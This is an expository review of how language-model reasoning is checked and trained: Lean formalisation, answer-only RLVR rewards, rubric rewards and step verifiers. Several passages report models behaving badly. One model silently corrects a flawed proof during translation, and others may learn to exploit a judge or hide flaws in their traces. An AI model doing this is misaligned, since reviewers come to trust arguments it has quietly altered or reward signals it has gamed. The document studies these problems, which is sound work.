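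The solver can also find a better argument than the one in the trace. In response B to the rolls problem, the reason given for "15 rolls remain" is that 6 + 9 = 15. If the premises include the number of trays, the number of rolls on each and the number sold, "15 rolls remain" follows from them, so the solver accepts it even though that argument doesn't appear in response B. To catch the error, the translation would have to preserve the reason as well as the claim.

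Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, test translations with concrete examples. One law-school admissions problem states that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation might require this for only one type of machine. The language model generates a case that the rule should allow (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one it should forbid (both repair televisions). The faulty translation allows both, which exposes the mistake.

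With GPT-4, translations passed all their tests on 21.7% of the law-school problems, and all the resulting answers were correct after the researchers fixed errors in the dataset. On four other sets of logic problems, between 25% and 75% passed, with similar accuracy. The method translates the problem and lets the solver answer it, so it doesn't check a reasoning trace. A model that misreads a rule could also write examples that fit its misreading. Raza and Milic-Frayling acknowledge that no such test can give a formal guarantee, because ordinary language is informal and often ambiguous.

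### What a complete formal proof guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean requires the whole argument to be written as code and checks that each step follows the rules of logic. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a proof that passes without unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not match the question. Lean would accept a proof that 6 + 9 = 15, for instance, but that statement contains no trays. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists the common mismatches:

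- a definition differs from the intended one;
- an assumption is missing, or there is an extra one;
- the proof has a different goal;
- "for all" or "there exists" applies to the wrong thing;
- a symbol has an unexpected default meaning. In Lean, for example, 6 − 9 is 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative.

A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes the statement true regardless of its conclusion. Someone has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original question, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

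Models can't always be trusted with that comparison. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends reviewing every statement before trying to prove it, and checking it again if attempts to prove it keep failing.

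Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. A prominent example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had proved that a smooth flow governed by the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time by developing a singularity. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

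Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they differ. In one lemma, the written proof controls a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs five more, because the two versions sum different infinite series. This Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't establish the written lemma, although the Lean proof as a whole establishes the theorem. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different form in Lean and is proved by a substantially different argument.

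Bastounis and colleagues argue that mathematicians still need to review the written proof, because checking the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

A smaller example shows how translating a flawed argument into Lean can hide the flaw. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, which could be mistaken for confirmation of the original argument.

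Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language in general, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No automatic translator can therefore be guaranteed to translate every mathematical text faithfully, though a mathematician can still carefully compare one written proof with one formal proof.

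Developers can make that comparison easier by having the Lean proof follow the written one closely. The instructions for *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalises mathematical research, require each intermediate result in the written proof to appear in the Lean version and play the same role there. The Lean version must also use the same method, such as contradiction or the same division into cases, although automatic tactics may finish routine steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) instead uses Lean to check individual steps, and counts a result as strong evidence only if the formal claim addresses the same step and has the same meaning. Under either rule, someone still has to judge whether two claims are equivalent in meaning.

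The written explanation may also come after the formal proof. Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way people can follow.

Neither version has to show how a model found the result. According to Axios, roughly 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a finished proof needn't record their search. Even for a simple trace like response A, a Lean version would be just as valid if the model had copied the 15 from a note in its prompt.

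## What training on final answers does to the reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives valid and flawed reasoning the same reward if both reach the right answer. Whether it improves a model's reasoning depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, and on what else training reinforces when that happens.

### How a right answer reinforces a flawed step

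Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, samples several responses to a question and compares them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the weight that each response gets, called its advantage, as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

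Training makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Of the four responses to the rolls problem, only A is valid. B gets 15 by adding 6 and 9, C gets the last subtraction wrong, and D is wrong throughout. The four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, in order, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces B's "6 + 9 = 15" as strongly as anything in A, and it discourages C's correct first step as strongly as D's mistakes.

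Comparing responses can still locate an error. A and C are identical until A gives 15 and C gives 14, so their opposite weights cancel on the shared text and training favours 15 over 14. But D also starts with "4 trays of 6 rolls make 4", so training pushes that opening up once and down twice, while it pushes B's opening up once. After this group, the model is slightly more likely to start as B does, by ignoring the number of trays.

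Other groups of four give different weights:

| Group | Valid trace, right answer | Flawed trace, right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 valid and right, 3 wrong | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| 1 flawed and right, 3 wrong | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 valid and right, 1 flawed and right, 2 wrong | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 valid and right, 1 flawed and right | 0 | 0 | none |

A lucky answer gets the largest boost when it is the only right answer in its group, which is most likely on hard problems. When every answer is right, all the advantages are 0, so training on that problem stops and any flaws in the reasoning remain.

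We can work out the average effect from the share of valid traces s, and the chances a and g that a valid and a flawed trace pass the check. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage in a large group is

(1 − s)(a − g)/σ for valid traces, and −s(a − g)/σ for flawed ones.

Valid traces therefore score higher on average whenever a is greater than g. On the harder problem set used earlier (s = 0.1, a = 0.9, g = 0.1), valid traces average +1.87 and flawed traces average −0.21. But half of the right answers come from flawed traces, and each of those traces gets +2.13, the same as a valid trace with a right answer.

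On a single problem, a valid trace earns more reward than one with a wrong answer, but no more than one that reaches the right answer by luck. Training on other problems can separate valid methods from lucky ones. B's method gives the wrong answer on most versions of the rolls problem, and each failure makes the model less likely to use it. But the model will keep using a flawed method that nearly always gives the right answer. For example, squaring half the sum gives the largest product of two whole numbers with a given sum only when that sum is even. If every such training problem has an even sum, training won't make the model less likely to use this method.

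### Early evidence from school mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. For answer feedback, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained the model to imitate those with right answers, and repeated the process. The only human reasoning this model saw was in five worked examples in the prompt. For step feedback, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions.

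At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each set-up. In the last column, the low end of each range counts errors that both raters found, and the high end counts errors that at least one found.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed traces |
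|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Solutions rated best by a reward model trained on answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

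With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave almost the same answer accuracy, but training on right answers led to nearly twice as many flawed traces. The raters disagreed often enough that the ranges for the two kinds of training overlap, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

The set-up in the last row also used only answer labels (and the five examples), which complicates the case for step feedback. The researchers kept the solution scored highest by a reward model trained on answer labels, rather than every solution with a right answer. The reward model's predictions matched human step labels better than they matched the answer labels it had learned from. In school mathematics, flawed steps usually lead to wrong answers, so a model that learns to predict wrong answers probably also learns to recognise flawed steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific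 to GSM8K. The method should work less well where flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer.

### The case that answer rewards favour valid reasoning

Studies of RLVR often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right. Yue and colleagues found that a base model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version when k is large. They suggested that RLVR only makes a model use its existing lines of reasoning more often.

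Wen and colleagues argue that many of the base model's successes after repeated attempts are luck. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer on each attempt, its chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, even if it never reasons validly. Their alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the same response has a right answer and a correct reasoning trace.

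If G responses include C with right answers, and D of those also have correct traces, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − (G − C choose k) / (G choose k)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K).

With 16 responses, 4 right answers and 1 correct trace among them, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to a version trained with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

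The result also depends on the starting model. For a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger model's traces, further RLVR on mathematics gave no clear advantage at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. RLVR on programming, however, gave such models a lasting advantage in pass@k. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming because the check runs the code.

Wen and colleagues use the average-advantage formulas above to explain why answer rewards can help. They assume that correct traces are more likely than incorrect ones to lead to right answers (a > g), and conclude that the share of correct traces rises with every update. They call this assumption the Logic Prior, and acknowledge that it can fail when a bias or factual error already in the model happens to produce right answers.

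The conclusion doesn't follow from that assumption alone. Suppose training can adjust the probability of each response to the rolls problem separately, and the model writes A 15% of the time, B 70%, and C and D 7.5% each. Valid traces always reach the right answer and flawed ones reach it 82% of the time, so a is greater than g. But the model samples B far more often than A, so an ordinary gradient update raises B's probability much more, and A's share falls. In a real model, learning from other problems may prevent this, but Wen and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't guarantee anything about generalisation.

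When they repeated the RLVR run, the share of right answers with correct traces began rising early in training. After 400 steps, the model answered nearly all of one large group of training questions correctly, so answer rewards could do little more on those questions, but the median share of right answers with correct traces was still only about 70%.

### How far to trust the judge

There were too many traces to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one three times without the reference answer. They report results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They note that requiring three passes cuts the rate of wrongly accepted traces from p to p³, but this holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent.

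Large K also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose 10% of responses reach the right answer by luck and the judge wrongly passes 2% of those. The chance of at least one such pass in 1,024 attempts is 87%, so a model that never reasons validly would score 87% on CoT-Pass@1024.

Leniency of this kind would help the base model catch up, so it can't easily explain why the trained model stayed ahead. The lead could be explained, though, if the judge was too strict with the base model's traces. To check for this, the researchers read cases where the base model had a few right answers but the judge rejected all of its traces, and they agreed with the rejections. In one case, the model had assumed that the rhombus in the problem was a square. This supports the result on AIME, although the researchers could check only some of the cases.

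Wen and colleagues suggest that the rise during training could also mean the model learned to write traces in which this judge finds no errors. The model could do that by writing valid traces or by writing traces whose flaws are harder to see.

They also trained the base model to imitate the traces. Traces from later in RLVR produced better accuracy on new problems, including traces that the judge had marked as flawed. A useful training example can therefore contain errors, so this test is weak evidence that the reasoning in the traces is valid.

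### Rewarding the argument with a rubric

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* compares rewarding the final answer with rewarding the whole argument. A miracle step is a sudden jump to a correct result that the previous steps don't support. The researchers suspected that the model was recalling the answer from memory. When they made a model trained on answer rewards respond without writing out its reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where other kinds of flawed reasoning had ended in the right answer. This is consistent with recall, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't proof.

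They built the alternative reward in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. The rubric had to be fair to any valid method.
2. Gemini used the rubrics to score many solutions.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to reproduce those scores from the problem, the rubric and the solution.

They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, changing only the reward. One copy got 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the other got its rubric score.

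On AIME 2024, the rubric reward improved the answers as well as the reasoning. The answer-trained model got at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model did so on 84%. When the solution also had to pass a check by Gemini, the figures were 26.7% and 62.6%.

Two solutions to the same problem show how the flaws changed. In the problem, each round reflects a point in one axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the other axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The answer-trained model counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it reversed only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because every two rounds return the point to where it was. The rubric-trained model proved this fact and used it correctly, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in a final check.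 Both solutions are false positives, but only the answer-trained model's method was unsound.

Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and failures to check conditions, such as whether a divisor is zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

The 71% figure may be too favourable. The researchers left out flawed solutions that had received a perfect rubric score from Gemini, because the rubric reward could not have corrected those. But training on rubric scores should teach a model to avoid the flaws that lower its score, so the flaws that remain are the ones most likely to be missing from the count. The reward model also missed flaws in a separate test, where 17.6% of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10 were false positives.

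Gemini's check is stricter than the human annotators'. Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they accepted and passed 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. It wrongly rejected about the same share of sound solutions from both models, which suggests that it didn't favour the rubric-trained one. However, Gemini was given the reference answers and also supplied the rubrics and training scores, so errors it tends to miss could affect both the reward and the test.

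It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using rubrics and how much from learning from Gemini. Separating the two would require having Gemini score solutions without rubrics, which the researchers considered too expensive.

The rubric study is consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings. It compared two ways of training, while they compared a model before and after training on answers. Rewarding correct answers can improve on the base model's reasoning and still leave many flaws that rewarding the argument would reduce.

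### Do answers contain enough information to learn from?

A developer might hope that enough final answers could replace step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that each step earns a reward and that the data give only the total for each trace. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, then uses them as if they were real step feedback. For a new model, the error in its estimated average reward is at most about

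√(H³ · C · log(N/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of traces, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is high when the new model often takes steps that are rare in the data. If C stays the same, doubling the length of the traces may therefore require up to eight times as many traces, but not exponentially more.

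Coverage is a hard condition for language models to meet. The formula compares how often the old and new models reach the same situation and take the same step, and for a language model the situation is normally everything written so far. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 steps, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. Treating traces with the same meaning as the same situation would lower C, but this only works if the wording doesn't affect what follows.

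Jia and colleagues also show that when rollouts are available, a step's advantage, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success, can safely replace step rewards. Math-Shepherd's labels instead score a step by the chance of success after it. A step that cuts the chance from 60% to 50% has a lower advantage than one that raises it from 10% to 20%, although the first leaves the model more likely to succeed. They prove that training on advantages can lead to the highest possible reward, while training on the chances themselves may not.

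Other results show when a model can learn from fewer examples if they include the reasoning steps. Suppose the baker sells exactly one trayful in 99 of every 100 training problems. A model that subtracts the number on a tray instead of the number sold will be wrong on only 1% of them. After 100 examples with only final answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them contradicts this rule. If the examples include traces that show where each number comes from, the first one contradicts it.

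Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a measure. From the rules that get more than a share ε of answers wrong, they pick the one whose traces and answers most often match the correct ones. If its trace and answer both match with probability p, the information per example is −log p. The number of examples needed is proportional to 1/(−log p) with traces and to 1/ε without them. If ε is 1% and p is 50%, traces cut the number of examples by a factor of about 69. If the traces add no information beyond the answers, −log p is about ε, and training with traces takes about as many examples as training on answers alone.

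*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies how the number of training examples a learner needs grows with the length of the trace. The learner tries to predict the last token produced by an unknown rule that writes one token at a time. If it sees the whole trace, the number doesn't grow with length, provided the set of possible rules isn't too complex. If it sees only the last token, the number can grow at any rate from not at all to in proportion to length, depending on the set of rules.

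*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), considers a learner that has to judge whether a chain of n steps reaches the right answer. It states that answer labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. This applies only under "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two models can give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The thesis's two bounds don't support this ratio, because both grow in proportion to n, apart from logarithmic factors. An experiment on competition mathematics found a ratio of 4.8, close to the predicted 5.4, but it measured the ratio at only one average length, so it can't show how the ratio grows with n.

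These results are compatible. The bound from Jia and colleagues allows the amount of data to grow with the cube of the length, so supervising steps could still reduce the amount needed by a factor of n/ln n, as Guo points out, or by a factor proportional to length. The learning problems also differ. Jia and colleagues start from traces with rewards, Altabaa and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues use correct traces to imitate, and Guo uses labelled chains to train a verifier.

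In all four, success means a high reward or a correct prediction about the answer. If the reward is an answer check, a model that gets every answer right earns the highest possible reward even if all its traces are flawed. The small model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on swapped traces produced many right answers but no valid traces. More data can bring a model closer to the maximum reward, but that reward still won't depend on whether the traces are valid.

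### Learning a verifier and leaving the model alone

A developer can also keep the model fixed and check each step as the model writes it. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, analyse a system that works like this:

1. The model proposes a next step.
2. A learned verifier accepts or rejects it.
3. After a rejection, the model tries again. After an acceptance, it moves on to the next step.
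4. If too many attempts at a step fail, the system answers "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. It completes a ten-step trace without error 0.1% of the time. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model gets up to ten attempts at each one, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and repeated attempts give incorrect steps more chances to be accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct step and 1% of incorrect ones. If half of the proposed steps are correct, about 1% of the steps it accepts are wrong, but that share rises to about half if only one proposed step in a hundred is correct.

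Balcan and colleagues treat accepting a bad step and rejecting a good one as different kinds of mistake. A learner that must never accept a bad step can learn very slowly. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, it may reject good steps 1,023 times before it finds the right verifier, while a learner allowed both kinds of mistake makes at most 10. In the example they use to prove that learning can be this slow, allowing one wrong acceptance reduces the total number of mistakes to one.

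Their main theorem limits how often the finished system gives an incorrect trace and how often it declines to answer. Unlike the results on learning from answers, this guarantee covers the steps themselves, but it needs stronger assumptions. One of the candidate verifiers must always agree with an expert about which steps are correct, and the expert must check traces during training. For most problems, the model must also have some minimum chance of continuing correctly from any correct beginning.

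The verifier also has to learn from traces produced under its own decisions. If it wrongly rejects a good step, the model may respond with a kind of error that never appears when an expert does the checking. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on the expert's sessions can miss such errors. The expert doesn't have to be present if each problem has only a few correct traces and the developer has all of them, because a program can then label the steps by looking them up.

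### Choosing what to reward

Rewarding only final answers makes sense when users need only the answer, or when flawed reasoning rarely passes the answer check. These rewards need few resources and give a model less to exploit than a learned judge does. Developers can also vary the training problems so that methods that succeed by luck fail more often. Answer rewards are a poor choice when people will rely on the written reasoning, because it can still contain flaws after the model gets every training answer right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also lowered the causal importance or sufficiency of the reasoning on many of the tasks that Yu and colleagues tested.

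Rewarding the reasoning is worth the extra work when the working is part of the product, as in teaching, or when the model often gets hard problems right by luck. The rubric study needed only one call to Gemini per problem to write the rubrics, although scoring the training solutions took more. It also depended on Gemini's ability to solve the problems, so the approach is harder to use on problems beyond the best available models. A fixed reward model may also undervalue valid methods that first appear later in training. Where step labels are too expensive, a reward model trained on answers is a reasonable first option, given the results from Uesato and colleagues, and a checker trained with TIPS could be another source of step scores. In either case, people should read a sample of traces with right answers, since a rising reward could mean that the model has learned to exploit the checker.

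A separate verifier suits a developer who can't retrain the model, or who would rather get no answer than a bad argument. Balcan and colleagues analyze the approach theoretically and don't test it on large models, so the cost of enough expert checking is still unknown. Declining to answer can help even without step-by-step verification. The best set-up Uesato and colleagues tested reduced wrong answers from 12.7% to 2.7% by leaving 30% of questions unanswered.
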